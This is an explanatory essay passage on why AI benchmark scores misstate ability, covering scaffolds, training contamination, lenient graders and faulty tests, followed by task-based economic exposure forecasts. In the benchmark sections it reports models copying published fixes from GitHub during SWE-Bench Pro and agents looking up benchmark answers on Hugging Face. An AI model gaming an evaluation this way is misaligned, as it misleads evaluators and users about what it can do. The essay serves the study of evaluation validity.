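A higher score in a new scaffold shows hidden ability only if the gain carries over to new tasks. In the notation used earlier, the quantity to measure is

S(M, H₁, b, T′) − S(M, H₀, b, T′)

where H₀ is the old scaffold, H₁ is the new one, and T′ is a set of tasks that neither the designers nor a search program used in building H₁. The model M and the budget b stay the same. If the gain disappears on T′, people or the search program probably supplied the missing skill for the original tasks, a problem that also affects other benchmarks.

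Games can be new to different degrees. Other ARC-AGI-3 games use the same grid, controls and sequence of levels, so a scaffold with advice about the format could do well on them. Success in a different kind of game, such as NetHack, is stronger evidence that a scaffold generalizes.

Models can be fitted to a type of task as well. After Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, Guanghan Ning ran it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and that it only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, while Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

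The test also needs enough tasks or repeated runs. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged scaffold ten times on the same 20 games, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be luck.

A model may still have the ability after a failed test, since a different scaffold might bring it out. The tailored scaffold can also still be useful to someone who needs only that one task done.

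## When do benchmark scores overstate what models can do?

Scores can also be too high. In the Duke test, success on one game poorly predicted success on the next. Even when nobody has tuned a scaffold, a score can be too high because the model has seen the answers, the grader accepts poor work, the test provides help that users don't have, or the instructions are much clearer than a real request.

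### Models that have seen the answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests reject correct solutions.

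The tasks come from public code repositories, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI first noticed a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a framework for building websites. The tests for this task required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

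OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details they shouldn't have known. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID to give the line numbers of the fix. OpenAI also found signs that models do better on problems they have seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this adds to a score.

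Copying during the test is easier to measure. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of these, so copying had raised its score by about 16 percentage points (114 of the benchmark's 731 tasks). The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

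Web access is a tool, so when a model scores higher by finding solutions online, it can look as if the tester has closed an elicitation gap. Some benchmarks now try to separate the two. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark that lets agents use the internet but gives a score of zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution.

Answers can also leak through the scaffold. One of the agents that came with τ-bench has worked examples in its prompt. After Kapoor and colleagues had completed a large set of runs with this agent, an automated review of the logs showed that the examples overlapped with the test, so they discarded all of its results. The same kind of review showed other agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets.

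### Code that passes the tests but not a review

SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads a proposed change, called a "pull request" or PR, before merging it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which changes were human-written.

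The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections must reflect personal judgment. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the benchmark score before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

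The maintainers rejected some solutions only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected solutions broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, so their reviews were lenient in that respect.

The benchmark overstated what these agents delivered, but the models may have been able to deliver more. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce mergeable work.

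Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around the standard maintainers use to decide whether to merge code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which a solution must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for meeting the full list of criteria, which includes qualities such as readability.

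Besides running the project's tests, the grading process runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, and checks for changes to unrelated files. A language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a good solution isn't rejected over a function's name.

One task asks for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the function sends its output, each long warning will be split between two places. The maintainer had said that this problem would block the code from being merged.

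FrontierCode 2.0 came out in October 2026 with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

At least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions cleared every blocker, and the share is probably higher because a solution can clear them all and still lose points on other criteria. Maintainers therefore wouldn't necessarily reject the other 51%. Human code might also score below 100%. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code that the project had merged, and reviewers often found unusual cases that the merged code had missed. Without a human score like METR's 68%, it is hard to say how far 49.1% falls short of what a good programmer would score.

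Comparisons with older benchmarks can also exaggerate the effect of stricter grading. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 13.4% on FrontierCode. The 13.4% covers only the 50 hardest tasks in FrontierCode's first version. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, so the choice of hard tasks accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two reported scores.

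Graders that check only the form of an answer can inflate scores far more than software tests can. In the trade-records benchmark that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied, the original grader gave invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same score as correct ones. A file with no records got 0.648 if the accompanying report was tidy.

### Help that users don't have

Oracle feedback can raise a score a lot, as it did in AISI's tests on Humanity's Last Exam. Giving credit for the best of several submissions can also raise a score a lot.

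Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A user gets the full 67% only if they can recognise a correct answer, and they have to check about 3.4 answers per problem on average, stopping at the first correct one. A user who can't recognise one still gets only 20%. If checking an answer takes nearly as long as doing the work, the user gains little from the higher score.

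Some users do have this kind of help. Sumner's agents could run Bun's tests without limit, so a benchmark without feedback would have understated how well they could do the job. METR's agents likewise had less help than a human contributor gets from a reviewer. A score is too high for users with less help than the test provided, and may be too low for users with more.

A benchmark score also overstates what a model can do alone when the scaffold makes most of the decisions, as in the original trade-records benchmark. The score may still be accurate for the whole system. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues recommend either leaving those decisions to the model or reporting the score as the whole system's performance.

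### Requests that leave nothing out

In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, a model must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features to leave out, describe the hidden accuracy and speed tests, and require the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast. Cognition uses this task to argue that most coding benchmarks test whether a model can follow a careful specification.

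People who request code changes usually expect a programmer to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch a mistake, without being told to. FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Version 2.0 also has criteria for thoroughness. For example, if a request points out a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places.

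The revised version of SWE-Bench Pro takes the opposite approach. Dan and colleagues rewrote unclear instructions on the principle that they must state every new behaviour the hidden tests check. A second engineer then had to solve each rewritten task from the text alone. Two models have scores on both benchmarks:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 17.7% |
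| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 42.8% |

The models score nearly the same when the instructions are complete, but they are 25 points apart on FrontierCode, where the instructions are shorter. The tasks and grading also differ, so we can't attribute the whole change to shorter instructions. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the requests left out context, which is more direct evidence because the underlying tasks stayed the same.

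### Faulty tests also hide successes

Many of the same defects make scores too low. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or 82:

- In 49 tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One set of tests looks for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
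- In 26 tasks, the tests check for additional features. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 7 have other faults.

These 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the others. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page.

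METR found much less evidence of lost credit. For 27 issues, its maintainers reviewed solutions that the tests had rejected, and they would have merged a solution for only one. With such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's engineers, however, asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular solutions, which might have been wrong even where the test was unfair.

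If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could not score above about 84%. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%, so it passed at least 67 of them. It may have memorized the original fixes or guessed what the tests required, or some tasks may have been easier than the engineers thought. A test that requires an unstated detail can make the score too low for a capable model that has never seen the fix and too high for one that has.

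OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and a panel of engineers flagged 249. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names.

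Most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro probably lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in only 9.4% of the tasks. Of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed, 403 had the kind of defect that can cause correct solutions to fail, and 56 had weak tests or instructions that gave away the answer. However, 223 of the repairs only adjusted grading files and may have changed few results.

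Rewriting instructions sometimes had a large effect. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The original instructions were to keep names exactly as found, but the hidden test required removing the ending ".app". No system had solved the task before the correction, and all five that Dan and colleagues tried solved it afterwards.

It is not always clear when a missing detail makes a task unfair. An agent can learn a project's conventions by reading its code, and FrontierCode penalises agents that don't, but an agent can't work out an arbitrary function name that appears only in a hidden test. In its second audit, OpenAI tried to separate these cases by checking whether the surrounding code resolved the ambiguity.

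### An example with both errors

Let a false pass be a task that the grader marks as solved although the model copied an answer it couldn't have produced, or did work a user would reject. A false failure is good work that the grader rejects. Then

genuine successes = passes − false passes + false failures

Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks twice, first in a plain scaffold and then in one that makes it review its work before submitting. The tester publishes only the plain scaffold's score of 60.

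| | Plain scaffold | Scaffold with review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the grader passes | 60 | 68 |
| Passes with copied answers | 5 | 5 |
| Passes that a user would reject | 20 | 8 |
| Good solutions the grader rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Genuine successes | 40 | 60 |

Correcting the grading lowers the plain scaffold's score from 60 to 40. Switching scaffolds then raises the number of genuine successes from 40 to 60. The published score equals the best genuine result only by coincidence, and it still overstates what a company using the plain scaffold will get, which is 40 good solutions. Someone who wants to know what the model can do should expect at least 60. The first correction removes recorded successes that weren't real, and the second independently adds successes the model can achieve with a different scaffold.

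The faulty grader also understates the benefit of the review step. It shows a gain of 8 points when the real gain is 20, because much of the improvement is in solutions that it had already passed. The same grader could exaggerate a gain. If a third scaffold added web access and the model used it only to copy 15 more answers, the score would rise from 60 to 75 while genuine successes stayed at 40.

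## How do task-based economic forecasts treat tools?

Economists who forecast the effects of AI also work from lists of tasks, and they also have to assume what software surrounds the model. Their lists are far longer than any benchmark's, but they rarely run a model on the tasks. The usual method has three steps:

1. Split each occupation into tasks, normally with O*NET, which OpenAI also used for GDPval.
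2. Judge whether AI could substantially speed up each task. Labour economists call such a task "exposed". The word doesn't imply that anyone will lose a job.
3. Add up the exposed tasks across occupations, weighting each occupation by its number of workers or by its total wages.

The estimated share of work exposed depends on whether occupations are weighted by employment or by wages. Suppose an economy has 100 cleaners who earn $30,000 each and have 10% of their tasks exposed, and 50 analysts who earn $100,000 each and have 60% exposed. The exposed share is 27% when weighted by employment and 41% when weighted by wages.

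### Rating 19,265 tasks

The most widely cited ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a preprint by a team mostly from OpenAI. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for "general-purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine. The team used a version of O*NET with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks.

Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could handle only text, with up to 2,000 words of context, and knew nothing about the past year unless the worker supplied it. The raters then gave each task, or the broader work activity it belonged to, one of these labels:

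- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time the task takes, or would do so only by lowering the quality. Repairing factory equipment is E0 because most of the work needs hands.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, would cut the time by at least half at equal quality. Examples include translating a text and summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but it is "easy to imagine additional software" built on the model that would.
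- E3, exposure with image tools: the worker would also need a system that can read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues counted these tasks as E2 in their analysis.

Equal quality means the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The team admitted the threshold of half was somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of the ratings.

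Several of the abilities the instructions list under E2 are now ordinary scaffold features: reading documents longer than 2,000 words, looking up current facts online, and searching an organisation's files. The preprint treats the need for such additions as a minor obstacle, noting that GPT-4 on its own does not know what time it is, but "it's easy enough to give it a watch".

Other E2 tasks need more than software. The instructions give the example of contract negotiation, where each side could submit its view to a model, but many people would first have to agree to work that way. Prescribing allergy medicine is also E2, although a human still has to make the final decision. The label therefore covers tools that any 2026 agent has, programs that a company would have to build for itself, and changes in how people work together.

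### From 1.8% of jobs to 46%

To score an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues added up its labels in three ways:

- α = share of tasks rated E1
- β = share rated E1 + ½ × share rated E2
- ζ = share rated E1 + share rated E2

"GPTs are GPTs" uses three measures of how exposed jobs are to language models: α, β and ζ. α counts only what the model can do alone. ζ also gives full credit for what it can do with added software, and β gives half credit because someone still has to invest in building and adopting that software.

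A hypothetical occupation might have ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0. Its score is 20% if the E2 tasks, which depend on additional software, get no credit, 45% if they get half credit, and 70% if they get full credit. By these scores, AI affects more than half of the job only if the E2 tasks get full credit.

The final version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science* in 2024, estimates that about 1.8% of US jobs have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces and general training. The share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is added.

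The preprint has many other figures, and people often quote them without saying what they count. The table puts them in order.

| What the figure measures | Model alone | Half credit for software | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with over half their tasks affected (Science) | 1.8% | | just over 46% |
| Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed (preprint) | 3% | 19% | 49% |
| Occupations with half or more of their tasks exposed (preprint) | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
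| Average score of a task, human ratings (preprint) | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| Average score of a task, GPT-4's ratings (preprint) | 14% | 35% | 56% |

The preprint's best-known figure, that 80% of workers are exposed, uses half credit and a much lower threshold, counting workers as exposed if at least 10% of their tasks are.

Adding software multiplies the number of affected jobs by about 25 but only triples the share of exposed tasks, from 15% to 47%. The number of jobs rises so much because few occupations consist mainly of tasks that a model alone can speed up, while many have a mixture like the invented one above. With software, more than half of the tasks in many of these occupations become exposed, so they all count as affected at once. With a different cut-off, the same ratings would give a smaller contrast.

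The difference between 1.8% and 46% reflects raters' judgements about software they imagined. Nobody built that software or timed a worker using it. The labels for the model alone are also opinions, but a rater in 2023 could have tried the task in ChatGPT. Eloundou and colleagues called for further study of what the best models could actually do with these work activities.

### Where the raters disagreed

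The preprint has one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and they had little direct experience of most of the occupations.

For 80.8% of tasks, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether the model alone would be enough. But both judged it to be enough for only about 15% of tasks, and random labeling at those rates would produce 75% agreement. They agreed on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, for 82.1% of tasks, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

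The human raters and GPT-4 mostly agreed on which tasks language models might eventually speed up, but hardly at all on which ones needed extra software first. They could not reliably separate what the model does from what the scaffold adds. Their totals for the model alone were nearly the same, but they often chose different tasks. Their agreement on which tasks might eventually be sped up also doesn't show that anyone can build the software, since people and GPT-4 may share the same optimism.

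Newer models' estimates of the level of exposure also differ. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and others that gave the 2023 instructions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and found a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure. Better AI can't be the main reason for the spread, because the models are of similar age. They probably interpret the instructions differently, for example in how much software they count as easy to imagine.

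*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had eight models rate tasks in government jobs. The models agreed fairly well on how the tasks ranked but only moderately on their absolute scores, and the overall level of the scores changed when older models did the rating. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) proposes carrying such disagreement between models through to the final labour-market estimates instead of relying on one model's ratings.

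### How much should unbuilt software count?

The half credit in β is a convention. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the number of exposed workers with other values, using both GPT-4's 2023 ratings and a new set from seven open-weight models.

The new raters had to imagine a more capable system, an agent that can reason, plan, browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no custom connection to a company's internal systems. They also received recent news and research about AI. They had to break each task into parts and label the task based on the part that takes the most time. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

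| Credit for tasks that need added software or image tools | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Three-quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The choice of credit changes the result by a factor of 13 with the 2023 ratings and 3.5 with the 2026 ratings, because far fewer tasks now depend on the credit. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in this group, and the new raters put only 12% to 24% there. Most of the new raters also found more tasks that the system could speed up by itself, as expected given that the assumed system already includes a browser and office software.

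When tasks that need software get full credit, the 2026 ratings give 25 million fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings, although AI had improved greatly. The new raters rated many tasks as not exposed that GPT-4 had rated as faster with a little software. One reason may be the rule about the most time-consuming part, which stops a task from counting just because AI can draft the paperwork. When Mouchel and colleagues removed this rule, the news and the workplace information, the same seven models put 69 million workers above the threshold at half credit, instead of 39 million. The raters were also fairly small models, which may underestimate what larger ones can do.

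Mouchel and colleagues call the credit for software that doesn't exist yet "a choice that no data can settle". This is true while the software is only an idea. Once someone builds it, a trial can measure whether it halves the time, and the task can move into one of the other groups. Developers have since built much of the software that the 2023 raters had to imagine, but the old ratings still give it half credit. Economists were still using those ratings for employment research in 2026.

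### From occupations to companies

Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, applied the same ratings to individual companies. They took the number of employees in each occupation from Revelio Labs, a company that collects workforce data, and calculated

exposure of a firm = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ

where eᵢ is the share of the firm's employees in occupation i, and xᵢ is that occupation's exposure score. A firm with 80% of its staff in an occupation that scores 0.6 and 20% in one that scores 0.1 would have an exposure of 50%.

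Across 7,894 publicly traded US companies, an average of 17% of workers' tasks were exposed to a language model alone. The average rose to 47% when tasks exposed only with added software counted as half, and to 77% when they counted in full. Companies with more technology workers and more staff with AI skills had higher exposure. These averages are well above those for the whole economy, probably because listed companies employ many office workers.

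Labaschin and colleagues found that estimated exposure varied more between the three ways of counting software than between firms within any one of them. They conclude that connecting language models to company systems could bring large productivity gains. Because this conclusion rests on the 2023 ratings, it reflects the raters' expectations, applied to a different group of workers, and is not new evidence that the software works.

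### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Exposure ratings identify which tasks AI might affect, but they don't measure how much richer a country would become. To estimate that, a forecaster has to know how much money AI saves on each task. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu uses these savings to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

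The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem. In words, when an activity becomes cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises in proportion to the saving and to the activity's share of the economy. As a formula:

growth in TFP ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Here sᵢ is task i's share of GDP and cᵢ is the proportion by which AI cuts its cost. If a task makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For tasks with a combined share s and an average saving c, the sum is s × c. The approximation works best for small changes, and it covers savings on existing tasks but leaves out tasks that AI makes possible for the first time.

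Acemoglu fills in the numbers as follows:

1. About 20% of US work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks exposed to AI. This figure comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. About 23% of the exposed tasks will be profitable to automate within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building and running a system with the wages it would save. AI therefore affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks.
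3. On those tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs on average. Two experiments supply this figure, one with people doing professional writing and the other with customer-service staff.
4. Labour makes up slightly more than half of the cost of the tasks, and AI doesn't reduce the rest, such as buildings and equipment. The total saving is therefore about 14.4%.
5. TFP rises by 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

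Acemoglu presents 0.66% as an upper limit and argues that even this may be too high. The experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn, because success is easy to measure and the right decision depends little on context. Many later uses will involve harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and models have no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%. If the share of tasks stays at 4.6%, the average saving falls from 14.4% to about 11.5%.

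### Changing the tools in the calculation

Each of the three main inputs contains an assumption about tools, though without any mention of scaffolds. The 20% depends on what software the raters imagined. The 23% depends on the cost of adapting an AI system to a particular task. The 27% depends on the tools that participants had in the two experiments, which were an early chat assistant in one and a program that suggested replies in the other.

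The next table varies these assumptions. Its 15% (model alone) and 47% (full credit) come from the preprint's human ratings. These figures weight tasks equally rather than by wages, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Assumption | Exposed | Profitable | Cost saving | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's figures | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Model alone, no added software | 15% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.5% |
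| All the added software exists | 47% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| Cheaper tools make half of exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Tools halve the labour in each task | 20% | 23% | 26.7% | 1.2% |
| All the added software exists, is cheaper and halves the labour | 47% | 50% | 26.7% | 6.3% |

Each change alone roughly doubles the result, and together they raise it more than ninefold because the formula multiplies them. They would also tend to happen together, since an agent that can search a company's files without custom programming extends AI to more tasks and makes each one cheaper to automate.

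But the extra tasks would probably include more of the hard ones that Acemoglu has in mind, so the average saving on them could be lower than 14.4%. Anyone who raises the share of tasks to 47% but keeps the same saving is assuming that imagined software would work as well as the tools in the experiments.

The row with halved labour also shows a mismatch between the inputs. Eloundou and colleagues call a task exposed only if AI cuts the time by at least half, but Acemoglu applies an average labour saving of 27% to the tasks they selected. If the ratings were correct and workers got the full benefit, the saving would be at least 50%. The raters expected real savings to be smaller, which fits the lower figure, and that figure has the advantage of being measured. But the measurements date from the first generation of these tools, and the formula keeps the saving at that level for ten years.

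Other forecasters start from the same ratings. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines them with employment data and finds that AI could not replace any labour in 29% of jobs and could automate less than half of the work in another 29%.

### How the forecasts compare with benchmarks

A benchmark, an exposure rating and Acemoglu's calculation each need a list of tasks, a judgement of success and an assumption about tools, but they differ in which of these they hold fixed.

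| | List of tasks | Judgement of success | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed: the task set | Measured: a grader scores each attempt | Fixed: the tester's scaffold and budget |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Fixed: O*NET as it stood in 2023 | Estimated: a rater decides whether AI would halve the time | Varied: the model alone, or with added software |
| Acemoglu | Fixed: existing tasks and their share of the economy | Fixed: the average saving in two experiments | Fixed: implied by the three inputs |

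Only the benchmark tests whether the model succeeds, and testers can rerun it with every new model. An exposure rating stays the same until someone redoes it. Lund and colleagues point out that the 2023 scores describe one generation of models and one version of the task list, and that O*NET has since had twelve quarterly updates, which added, dropped and re-rated tasks.

When Eloundou and colleagues rate a task as exposed with added software, they are doing something similar to estimating the highest score a model could reach over a range of scaffolds and budgets, which most benchmark scores don't show. A benchmark tester can list the scaffolds in the range and run them. In the exposure ratings, the range is whatever software a rater finds easy to imagine, with no limit on what it costs to build. A rating can therefore cover a tool that nobody has made yet, which no test can do, but it can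 also cover one that wouldn't work. Acemoglu's 23% figure restores a limit on cost.

Some newer measures combine the approaches. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Dominski and Lee that rates the same occupations under five stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents, so the assumed tools vary. Lund and colleagues also count the Remote Labor Index as a new kind of exposure measure, because it replaces the rater's opinion with a test on real projects. But it covers only 240 projects, while Eloundou and colleagues could rate 19,265 tasks because the tasks didn't have to be performed.

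## Do those forecasts err in the same way as benchmarks?

They err partly in the same way. Forecasts and benchmarks both rely on lists of tasks, so a forecast built on O*NET also has gaps in coverage and leaves out work that nobody does yet. But a forecaster also has to predict what companies and customers will do with AI, and a mistake about that can be larger than any mistake about what a model can do.

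### What Acemoglu's estimate leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity:

- It takes over tasks that people do now.
- It helps people do their remaining tasks better, for example by giving them better information.
- It improves work that machines already do, such as stock control or IT security. Economists call this the deepening of automation.
- It creates new tasks and products.

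The estimate of 0.66% over ten years doesn't include the last two. Acemoglu leaves out deepening, arguing that generative AI affects quite different tasks from the ones that robots and earlier software took over. This reason looks weak, since the kind of neural network that writes text can also control robots and detect card fraud. The omission could also be large. If machines do work worth 10% of GDP and AI makes that work 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 1%, which is more than Acemoglu's total.

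Acemoglu accepts that new tasks can raise productivity more than savings on existing ones, but sets them aside partly because some may be harmful, such as manipulative advertising. Acemoglu estimates that harmful new uses could add about 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. This is a good reason to doubt that growth would make people better off, but it doesn't imply that there would be less growth.

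Acemoglu also thought AI was unlikely to produce large-scale advances in science within ten years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, says AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development.

Forecasts can include new tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, divides a job's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, helps with, automates or creates. However, someone still has to guess how many tasks AI will create and what they will be worth, because no database lists them.

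### Electric motors in old factories

Factory electrification is the standard historical example of a gain that no task list would have predicted. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used this slow start to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how electrification proceeded after the slow start.

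In factories built around water wheels and steam engines, heavy shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Many owners first added electric motors to this system. Each motor turned one section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, remained popular until the 1920s.

Owners then began to give each machine its own motor, which saved energy and let them redesign the factory. Without overhead shafts, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

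For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

A forecaster in 1900 could have listed the tasks in a factory and estimated how much an electric motor would save on turning the shafts. The estimate might have been accurate for group drive, but it would have missed the gains from a new factory layout.

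The same history shows how long such gains can take. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, and replacing an old factory that still worked was usually unprofitable. David and Wright attribute the surge to both better motors and a change in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Electrification is also only one example, and people remember it because it eventually succeeded.

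### Why the order of tasks matters

O*NET lists an occupation's tasks but not the order in which people do them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that this order affects how much a company gains from AI. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI only drafts the report, the data scientist has to check the draft. If AI also fetches and analyses the data, they can still check just once, at the end, although an error somewhere is more likely. Demirer and colleagues call such a series of steps an AI chain.

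An invented example shows how much this can change a forecast. Suppose three consecutive steps take a person 60 minutes each. Each check of an agent's work takes 30 minutes and always catches a mistake, and the agent then redoes the work that was checked. The agent's own time is not counted. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability q, a person spends on average 3 × 30/q minutes when checking every step, and 30/q³ minutes when checking only the end result.

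| Agent's success rate per step | All by hand | Check every step | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 minutes | 225 minutes | 469 minutes |
| 50% | 180 minutes | 180 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 70% | 180 minutes | 129 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 90% | 180 minutes | 100 minutes | 41 minutes |

A rise from 40% to 50% would show up on a benchmark but save the company nothing. The rise from 50% to 70% cuts the time by more than half. Demirer and colleagues' model has the same kind of threshold, so steady progress on benchmarks can have little economic effect for a while and then a large one.

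The example also shows how an exposure rating can be too low. At a 90% success rate, a single step with its own check takes 33 minutes instead of 60. Eloundou and colleagues require the time to fall by at least half, so by their standard none of the three steps is exposed. Yet chaining the steps cuts their total time by 77%. If steps that only a person can do separated the three, the company could not chain them and would have to check each one.

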